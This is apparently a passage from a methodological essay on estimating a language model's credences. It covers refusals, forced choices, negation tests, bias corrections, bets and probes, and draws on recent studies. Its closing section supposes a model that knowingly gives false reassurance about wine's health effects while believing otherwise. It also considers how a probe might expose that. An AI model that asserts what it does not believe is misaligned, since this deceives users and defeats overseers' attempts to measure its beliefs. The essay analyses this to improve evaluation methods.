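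Recent models don't necessarily refuse when they write freely. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), six models wrote texts on 107 issues from the Swedish election. No model refused most of the time on any neutrally worded issue. But GPT's texts were mostly neutral or ambivalent on 77 issues, whereas Grok's mostly supported the proposition on 50. A forced choice would make GPT take a side on those 77 issues, and its answers could easily reflect the format more than any view it has. However, *Framing the Narrative* found that the assumptions built into a question had a particularly strong effect on free text.

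### What happens when the model may decline

The assent ratio drops non-answers, while a forced choice doesn't allow them. If the two give the same odds, it makes little difference which one a researcher uses. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful test, although it is about social bias and not credence. Ten open models chose between two options, such as a man and a woman applying for the same job. In one version the model had to choose, and in the other it could also select "Prefer not to answer". The researchers then excluded the replies that chose neither option and measured the gap between the two options' shares.

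Adding the option to decline changed the gap by at least 5 percentage points in 23 of their 50 combinations of model and benchmark, though they describe the effect as marginal. In questions about who should receive some advantage, Llama 3.1 70B had a gap of 77 points (a split of about 89 to 11) when it had to choose, and 33 points (about 66 to 34) among its remaining answers when it could decline. Llama 4's gap on the same questions increased from 22 points to 35. Dropping non-answers can therefore make a lean look either weaker or stronger than a forced choice does. Llama 3.1 declined 92 per cent of the time, so some of the change may have come from which questions it still answered.

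The format of a question can affect whether a model refuses. When Marcuzzi and colleagues asked which of two people should receive an advantage, the models chose "Prefer not to answer" between 38 and 98 per cent of the time. When the researchers asked about one person at a time, with "Yes", "No" and "Skip" as the options, the models skipped no more than 16 per cent of the questions.

A forced estimate far from 0.5 is not enough to show that a model has a view, because a model without one may not divide its forced answers evenly. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that models are poor at this even when told to answer at random. Under that instruction, Llama 3.1 70B still had a gap of 72 points on the questions about advantages. The gap also depended on whether the model reasoned first. Without reasoning, Llama's ordinary forced choices had a gap of only 24 points.

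Letting a model decline can nevertheless help show how strong its preference is. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models to compare pairs of values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and then to choose between actions in realistic dilemmas. In one condition the models had to choose, and in another they could answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". When models compared values in the abstract, they gave one of these neutral answers between 48.2 and 100 per cent of the time.

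Allowing neutral answers about the abstract values, but not in the dilemmas, made the two rankings agree better. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7, where 1 means identical order. This is probably because the model declined to choose when its preference was weak, which left more reliable comparisons. But when Mahajan and colleagues also allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few choices were left to produce a good ranking.

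These models answered each question deterministically, so their forced choices didn't show how strong a preference was. A researcher who samples many replies at a temperature of 1 has less need for a neutral option, if a weak preference produces a mixture of answers.

### A comparison on harmless propositions

Readers can compare free and forced answers with propositions that are harmless but not too easy. For example, they could ask a model whether the Nile is longer than the Amazon, whether a hot dog is a sandwich, or whether Haydn wrote better symphonies than Mozart. The model may answer the first nearly every time and decline to give an opinion on the last.

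For each proposition, an experimenter can ask "Is it the case that p?" 200 times at a temperature of 1, in a new conversation each time, then sort the replies and calculate the assent ratio and the worst-case bounds. The experimenter can then ask the same question 200 times with "Answer only yes or no" added, and calculate the share of "yes" among the answers. Repeating this second step with "Answer only no or yes" would check whether the order matters, and asking about the negation of each proposition would help detect a tendency to agree. The forced estimate should come from a changed prompt, because an estimate made by blocking all but two tokens would match the Yes-No approximation whatever the model believed.

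Some of the difference between the estimates will be due to chance. If the wine model's free ratio is 0.64 from 100 answers and its forced estimate is 0.80 from 200, the standard errors are 0.048 and 0.028. The standard error of the difference is √(0.048² + 0.028²) = 0.056. The difference of 0.16 is nearly three times that, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

The propositions that the model almost always answers even without the instruction serve as a control. If the forced estimate for these differs from the free ratio, the instruction must have changed the answers, because too few were missing to explain the difference. The best controls have ratios well away from 0 and 1, where a change is easier to detect. Doubling the odds would raise a ratio of 0.64 to 0.78, but would raise 0.99 only to 0.995.

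With a free ratio of 0.64 and bounds of 0.32 and 0.82, the wine model's results could be read as follows:

| Forced estimate | Change on the control propositions | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | Little or none | The model withholds assents and dissents about equally often, or the same caution affects its forced answers |
| 0.80 | Little or none | The model mostly withholds assents |
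| 0.80 | A similar increase in the odds | The instruction makes the model say "yes" more often |
| 0.90 | Any | The instruction changed at least some answers, because 0.90 is outside the bounds |

Even the second row is not conclusive. An instruction that has no effect on a question about rivers may still affect one about health, because training may have made the model cautious only about health. And if both estimates are 0.64, the model may have learned to say "no" when it can't refuse, for the same reason it refuses when it can. Agreement between the two estimates is therefore better evidence when the free replies include few refusals, or when the refusals have no obvious connection with one of the answers.

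## Checking a credence estimate against other evidence

A correction or a changed prompt may still give the wrong number, so it helps to compare the estimate with other evidence about the model's credence. The easiest check is to ask about the negation. If the estimates for p and not-p don't sum to 1, either the model is incoherent or at least one estimate is wrong.

### The negated question

The wine model has a credence of 0.8 in p, the claim that a glass of wine a day shortens life. When asked about p, it withholds 60 per cent of its assents and 10 per cent of its dissents. Its response to not-p depends on why it withholds answers.

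Suppose the model tends to avoid calling wine harmful, however the question is phrased. If someone asks "Is it false that a glass of wine a day shortens life?", "yes" is the reassuring answer, and the model withholds only 10 per cent of its assents. It withholds 60 per cent of its dissents, because they would imply that wine is harmful. Its assent probability is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, its dissent probability is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and its assent ratio for not-p is 0.36. The ratios for p and not-p, 0.64 and 0.36, sum to exactly 1, although each is wrong by 0.16.

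If the model is instead reluctant to say "yes" to any health claim, its ratio for not-p is 0.10, as calculated earlier. The ratios for p and not-p then sum to 0.74 rather than 1, which reveals the fault.

| What the model avoids | Ratio for p | Ratio for not-p | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Calling wine harmful | 0.64 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Saying "yes" | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.74 |

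A model may have both kinds of reluctance. Let o be the true odds of p, h the factor by which reluctance to call wine harmful changes the odds, and y the factor for reluctance to say "yes". Then

measured odds of p = o × h × y

measured odds of not-p = y / (o × h)

Multiplying the two odds gives y², so the researcher can find y. In the last row of the table, the odds are 1.78 and 0.11, their product is 0.198, and y is 0.44. Dividing the odds of p by the odds of not-p gives (o × h)², which is the correction used earlier for a tendency to agree in forced answers. This correction recovers the true credence of 0.80 when the model avoids only the word "yes". When the model avoids calling wine harmful, the estimate stays at 0.64, because o and h always appear multiplied together and asking more negated questions cannot separate them.

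### Why agreement is a norm

Hofweber and colleagues hold that a model that doesn't assent to not-p as strongly as it dissents from p is irrational but still has credences. The same is true of people who are confident in both a claim and its negation. If matching assent and dissent in this way were required for having credences, and not just for being rational, the negation test could never find an incoherent believer.

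Whether the coherence norm applies depends on how developers trained the model. A model trained only to predict text that contains contradictions may well give both p and not-p a credence above 0.5, and on this view that is not an error. The norm applies once developers fine-tune the model for truthfulness, because Joyce's accuracy argument is then a reason for its credences to be coherent.

Hofweber and colleagues' version of the requirement, however, compares the raw probabilities of assent and dissent, so a model can violate it by refusing to answer. Suppose a model with a credence of 0.8 in p answers the question about p only half the time but always answers the question about not-p. It dissents from p with probability 0.10 and assents to not-p with probability 0.20, so it fails the requirement. Yet its ratios of assent to assent plus dissent, 0.80 for p and 0.20 for not-p, are coherent.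 It seems better to test whether these ratios sum to 1.

### Negation tests on recent models

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) put negated questions to Jev, the commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and to Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight chat model, with its reasoning turned off. The test items were 100 sentence pairs, in which the second sentence might follow from the first, contradict it or do neither, and 60 medical research questions. Each item had three possible labels, exactly one of them correct. For each label, the researchers asked whether it was correct and, in a separate request, whether it was not correct.

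Qwen's probabilities were obtained in two ways, by reading the first token and by asking the model to state them. In the table, a probability above 0.5 counts as "yes" and one below 0.5 counts as "no".

| Source of the probabilities | Average distance of the sum from 1 | "Yes" to both (of 480) | "No" to both (of 480) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen, first token | 0.293 | 4 | 196 |
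| Qwen, stated | 0.122 | 47 | 10 |

When the label was "entailment", Qwen's first-token probabilities averaged 0.11 for "the label is entailment" and only 0.42 for "the label is not entailment".

Refusals explain almost none of this. The first-token method drops non-answers, as the Yes-No approximation does, but Li and colleagues recorded how much probability it dropped. The median total probability of "yes" and "no" was 0.968. Excluding pairs in which either total was below 0.8 changed the average distance only from 0.293 to 0.292. Missing answers may matter more for questions that join two labels with "or", where about 30 per cent of the totals were below 0.8. Excluding those lowered the corresponding distance from 0.343 to 0.278, but also changed which questions were in the sample.

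The wine model's sum of 0.74 misses 1 by 0.26, slightly less than Qwen's average miss. A model that nearly always answers can therefore fail the negation test just as badly, so failure is weak evidence of content-dependent refusal. Part of the failure may also come from the method, since Qwen leaned towards "no" on its first tokens and towards "yes" in its stated probabilities.

Small failures are even harder to interpret. Jev's average distance of 0.064 was about five times what random variation between identical requests would produce. But Jev's answers also differed by 0.060 on average when Li and colleagues described the same event as "not X" and as "either Y or Z". Much of its apparent incoherence could therefore be sensitivity to wording. Some models do much better on this test. According to a study that Li and colleagues cite, GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its negation sum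 to almost exactly 1.

### A bias towards "yes" or "no"

A model that never refuses can still favour one answer regardless of the question. If the wine model always answered but its odds of saying "yes" were 4/9 of what they should be, its ratios for p and not-p would be 0.64 and 0.10. These are the same ratios as when it avoided saying "yes" by refusing. Only the share of non-answers distinguishes the two cases.

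Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, measured this bias in 12 open-weight models. Half of their yes-or-no questions had the answer "yes", but the models generally said "no" too often. To correct for this, they take about 100 questions with known answers, half "yes" and half "no", and average the logprob of each answer over the set. They then subtract the averages from the logprobs for every other question:

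corrected logprob of "yes" = logprob of "yes" − average logprob of "yes"

and likewise for "no". This moves the log-odds of "yes" by the same amount on every question.

The correction can greatly improve the accuracy of a model that has only been pre-trained. On a set of reading comprehension questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave one of the two answers about 91 per cent of the time and was right on 59.0 per cent. After the correction, its answers were split almost evenly and it was right on 87.9 per cent. The fine-tuned version improved much less, from 86.6 to 88.7 per cent. On questions about the properties of animals and objects, the fine-tuned version's bias shrank but its accuracy stayed at 86.3 per cent.

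A correction calculated for one kind of question often fails on another. Bhatt and Ivanova counted a correction as transferring successfully if it kept at least 80 per cent of both the gain in accuracy and the reduction in bias. Twenty-two per cent of transfers to a different dataset succeeded, as did 10 per cent of transfers to a different model or prompt. A researcher who wants to correct the wine estimate should therefore calculate the correction from other health questions, using the same wording and the same model.

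Contested moral questions have no answer key, but a set of them can still be balanced between true and false if it includes each proposition with its negation, because half of its members are then true whatever the facts are. However, models may treat negated questions differently, as Qwen does.

The method uses only the probabilities of the listed answers, so refusals can affect it in the same way they affect the Yes-No approximation. Suppose the wine model withholds "yes" on every health question often enough to multiply its odds of "yes" by the same factor of 4/9. On a balanced set, its average log-odds of "yes" would be −0.81 instead of 0, and correcting for this would raise the estimate from 0.64 to 0.80. If the model avoids only bad news, and "yes" is bad news as often as "no", the effects cancel out over the set and the correction leaves the estimate at 0.64.

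The method also assumes that an unbiased model would have average log-odds of 0 on a balanced set. A model that is very sure of true claims but only mildly doubtful about false ones would have a positive average, and the correction would remove some of its justified confidence. This is a problem for measuring a credence, though it matters little if the goal is only to find the right answer more often.

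### A model with known evidence

Even without these biases, an incoherent result can be hard to interpret. Hofweber and colleagues point out that developers usually train a model on text full of contradictions before they fine-tune it to be truthful. If the model then contradicts itself, it may be irrational, or it may have learned the contradictory text well. Researchers would need to control the training text to tell which explanation is right.

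Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, trained a small model from scratch on 204 million tokens of artificial text about a hypothetical world. The names and relations came from Wikidata, a public database, and the sentences had a fixed form, such as "Arthur Green educated at GT school of architecture". The researchers generated ten sentences for each fact. At least six of the ten agreed, and the others could contradict them. Some facts made others more likely. For example, a person's school made certain occupations more likely. The researchers also included sentences that stated that a claim was true or false, or combined claims using "and", "or" and "not".

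The researchers had written the rules behind the text, so they could calculate the credences of an ideal Bayesian reasoner that starts with no preference between the possible answers and treats each sentence as evidence. They compared the model's token probabilities with these credences.

The model's most likely answer agreed with the Bayesian one 92 to 96 per cent of the time, depending on the kind of question. But its probabilities differed from the Bayesian ones by 0.23 to 0.24 on average. The probability that it would complete a sentence with a given answer differed by 0.40 on average from the probability that it would call the completed sentence true. The sum of its probabilities of "true" for a claim and for the claim's negation differed from 1 by 0.22.

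Hofweber and colleagues describe the study more favourably. They say the model's probabilities appear to track the incoherence of its training text, and they take this to suggest that rational norms have some effect on the model. That seems optimistic given such large errors, and Hase and colleagues themselves conclude that the model doesn't respect basic rules of probability.

They mainly wanted to know whether editing one fact in the model, such as a person's school, would also change its view of a related fact, such as the person's occupation. When the Bayesian reasoner would change its answer to the related question, the edited model gave the new answer 1 per cent of the time.

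Refusals can't have caused any of these errors. The training text contained no refusals or disclaimers, and the model easily learned that the probabilities of "true" and "false" should sum to 1. The study shows that token probabilities can favour the right answer and still be a poor measure of how strongly the evidence supports it. This may not hold for a commercial chatbot, because the model had only 83 million parameters and seems to have memorised sentences containing "and", "or" and "not" without learning what the words mean. It also hadn't been fine-tuned for truthfulness, so by Hofweber and colleagues' argument it may have had no beliefs to measure.

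The same design could test the assent ratio directly. Researchers could train one model on text in which some of the "true" and "false" labels are replaced with refusals, at rates they choose, and a second model on the text without the refusals. They could then measure how close each correction brings the first model's estimates to the second's.

### Stated confidence

A researcher can also ask the model to state its credence as a number. Hase and colleagues explain why this number may differ from the assent ratio. A model that is 80 per cent sure that Beyoncé's latest album is *Cowboy Carter* could give that answer with probability 0.8. It could also give that answer every time and add that it is 80 per cent sure. Token probabilities show the uncertainty only in the first case. Fine-tuning may move a model from one way of expressing uncertainty to the other, and Hase and colleagues argue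 that we don't know which one current models use.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) compared three measures of confidence on 1,500 short factual questions, using Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking. For the first, the model stated the probability that its answer was correct. For the second, it judged the answer true or false, and the researchers divided the probability of "true" by the combined probability of "true" and "false", as in the assent ratio. For the third, they sampled 16 answers to each question and found the share that agreed.

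| Measure | Calibration error (0 is best) | Ranking of right above wrong answers (0.5 is chance, 1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.778 | 0.559 |
| Share of "true" | 0.700 | 0.596 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.251 | 0.825 |

The model nearly always stated probabilities close to 1, even when it gave different answers to the same question on different occasions. The probabilities it stated for those different answers should have summed to 1, but the sum was off by about 5 on average.

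Estimating confidence from agreement between samples did better but still gave incoherent results. Some questions had two steps, such as finding a person and then a fact about that person. The model should be at least as confident about the second step, given the answer to the first, as about the whole question, because answering the whole question correctly requires getting the second step right. In 31 per cent of cases it was less confident.

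Sampling measures a model's credence in an answer only if the model gives that answer at a rate equal to its credence. Matta and colleagues call this assumption sampling faithfulness and note that earlier work usually left it unstated. Inferring credence from the assent ratio requires the same assumption.

Refusals affect stated confidence too, because a model that won't discuss the health effects of wine may also decline to state its confidence in claims about them. Matta and colleagues excluded replies in which the model declined to answer or ran out of space, so their results provide little evidence about questions that a model avoids. Li and colleagues got a usable number from Qwen every time, but 70 per cent of the numbers were either 0.95 or 0.05. A number can also be a way of refusing, as in Arnold and colleagues' study of informants, where many models apparently declined to judge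 by answering exactly 0.5.

If the wine model stated a probability of 0.8, that would be some reason to think it withholds assents, especially since 0.8 lies within the worst-case bounds of 0.32 and 0.82. A stated probability of 0.5 would be much weaker evidence.

### Choices between bets

A bet requires the model to choose but not to assert anything. The researcher could offer the wine model a choice between £100 if a glass of wine a day shortens life and £100 with a known chance x, then repeat the offer with different values of x. If the model prefers the bet on wine whenever x is below 0.8 and the known chance whenever x is above 0.8, its credence is 0.8. Smolin and Wilder included bets among the prompts in their experiments and found that a single hidden number explained most of what capable models did.

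A model may also refuse to bet at all, or refuse only when it would otherwise bet that wine is harmful. If it refused every time it would have made that bet, the refusals would stop once x rose above 0.8, which would reveal its credence. In practice, refusals are unlikely to match the model's choices so closely.

Bets can also test an estimate without the model choosing anything. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) treats a model's credences as prices and asks how much an outside trader could be sure to win. When the wine model avoids saying "yes", its ratios are 0.64 for p and 0.10 for not-p. A trader can buy a £1 ticket on each for £0.74 in total, which is a Dutch book with a sure profit of £0.26. Buying half of each ticket, or one ticket's worth in total, gives a sure profit of £0.13. By a known theorem, the largest sure profit from one ticket's worth of trades equals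 the distance to the nearest coherent credences. Here, those credences are 0.77 and 0.23, each 0.13 away from the measured ratio.

Dragonevskiy also considers a trader who exploits differences between wordings. Suppose half of a model's training text comes from authors who assert p and half from authors who deny it, and the two groups write in different styles. A model that predicts the text perfectly will give p a higher probability in the first group's style than in the second's, perhaps 0.7 and 0.3. The trader buys a bet on p at £0.30, sells it at £0.70 and makes £0.40 whether or not p is true. Training on more text of the same kind wouldn't remove the difference, because the model already predicts such text perfectly.

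In tests on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, Dragonevskiy found that betting on both a claim and its negation, or on the same claim in different formats, could guarantee a profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked. The betting prices leave out non-answers, so refusals can create a guaranteed profit, as when the wine model avoids saying "yes", or hide an error, as when it avoids calling wine harmful.

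### Classifiers trained on internal activity

Probes avoid the problem of non-answers most directly, because they need no reply from the model. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) used probes with three classes: true, false and neither. They interpret "neither" as suspended belief. They tested 12 fine-tuned models on statements about where cities are, what medicines are used for and what words mean.

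The probe's extra class, "neither", could help explain a refusal. If the wine model refuses to answer but the probe classifies the statement as true, the refusal probably results from a policy. If the probe classifies the statement as "neither", the model may have no settled view.

To turn the three probabilities into a credence, a researcher has to decide whether to keep or drop "neither". Suppose the probe gives the wine statement 0.56 for true, 0.14 for false and 0.30 for neither. Dropping "neither" gives a credence of 0.80 (0.56/0.70), and keeping it gives 0.56. A similar choice arises with non-answers. Dies and colleagues keep "neither", so suspended belief lowers the credence.

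One test of how stable a belief is pairs a statement P that the model believes with every other statement x that it doesn't disbelieve, and applies a probe to "Given x, P". The stability of P is the share of these pairs in which the probability the probe assigns to P being true stays above a threshold. The threshold is the lowest probability of "true" for any statement that the probe classifies as a belief. In the typical model, average stability was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for word meanings.

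A belief's stability provides information that its credence alone does not. A statement's probability accounted for less than half of the variation in its stability. Among beliefs with similar probabilities, the less stable ones shifted more when a user repeatedly challenged them, in 83 per cent of the combinations of model and subject. Pressing a model for an answer might therefore change a less stable belief more than a stable one with the same credence.

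The probabilities were also roughly coherent. Dies and colleagues calculated how much the probabilities for P, x and "Given x, P" would have to change to be coherent. The median adjustment was between 0.015 and 0.062, depending on the subject. These figures aren't comparable with the 0.293 for Qwen's first tokens, because they spread the error over nine probabilities and allow for a third truth value.

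Fine-tuning a model to refuse can still affect a probe indirectly, because it also changes the model's internal activity. Keeling and Street's doubt about whether the information that probes find amounts to belief also applies here. If a probe and an assent ratio both give 0.8, that is good evidence for the estimate, because they are unlikely to share errors. If they differ, the probe isn't necessarily more accurate.

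### Calibration, coherence and faithfulness

These checks test three different properties, none of which guarantees either of the others. Calibration is how well credences match the facts, coherence is how consistent they are with one another, and faithfulness is how well an estimate matches the model's actual credence.

A perfectly calibrated set of credences can be incoherent. Suppose a model gives a credence of 0.75 to each of four claims, three of which are true, and 0.25 to each of four others, one of which is true. It gives 0.5 to the negations of all eight. Four of the negations are true, so the model is calibrated at every level of confidence, but its credences in a claim and its negation never sum to 1. Matta and colleagues give a simpler example, in which a model that is right 60 per cent of the time assigns 0.6 to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but its credences don't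 distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

Coherent credences can also be badly calibrated. A model that is certain of a hundred falsehoods, and certain that their negations are false, is perfectly coherent about each pair. When Dragonevskiy trained models to offer no profit to a trader, the profit from negations fell about a hundredfold, but half of the training runs produced uninformative credences. Adding a term that rewarded calibration solved this in the smaller models. At 7 billion parameters, near-perfect coherence came with near-certainty on most questions, so some of the coherence may have been due to overconfidence.

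Coherence tests can still detect some calibration errors. Each item that Li and colleagues used had exactly one correct label out of three, so the average probability of a label should have been 1/3. Jev's average was 0.38, so we can tell, without knowing which labels were correct, that it was overconfident about single labels.

Faithfulness is the most important property of a credence estimate and the hardest to test. The wine model's ratios of 0.64 and 0.36 are coherent, and they would also be calibrated if 64 per cent of the claims with a ratio of 0.64 were true. They would still be unfaithful to a model whose credence is 0.8. If a model's credences are incoherent and mistaken, a faithful estimate of them should be too.

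Matta and colleagues use "faithfulness" in a weaker sense, to mean that the estimate doesn't change when a question or an answer is reworded. An estimate that does change can't be faithful to a single credence. But a stable estimate may still be wrong, since a method that returned 0.5 for every proposition would pass this test.

### When the model lies

Hofweber and colleagues limit their account to revealed belief, so it doesn't work for a model that can lie. They doubt whether we can make sense of what a model believes apart from the text it produces, and they don't try to.

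Suppose the wine model still has a credence of 0.8 that wine shortens life, but has learned to reassure people. It always answers, saying "no" to p 95 per cent of the time and "yes" to not-p 95 per cent of the time. Its ratios are 0.05 and 0.95, which sum to 1, and the worst-case bounds are both 0.05 because there are no non-answers. If it is consistent, it will also state a probability of 5 per cent and bet accordingly, so all the evidence from its replies would support an estimate of 0.05 instead of 0.8.

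When a model refuses half the time, the bounds on its estimated credence are wide, so a researcher can see that answers are missing. If a developer then trains the model to stop refusing and it starts giving false reassurance instead, the bounds will narrow but the estimate will become less accurate. A probe might reveal that the model doesn't believe its reassurances, but only if it detects what the model believes and not what it is about to say.
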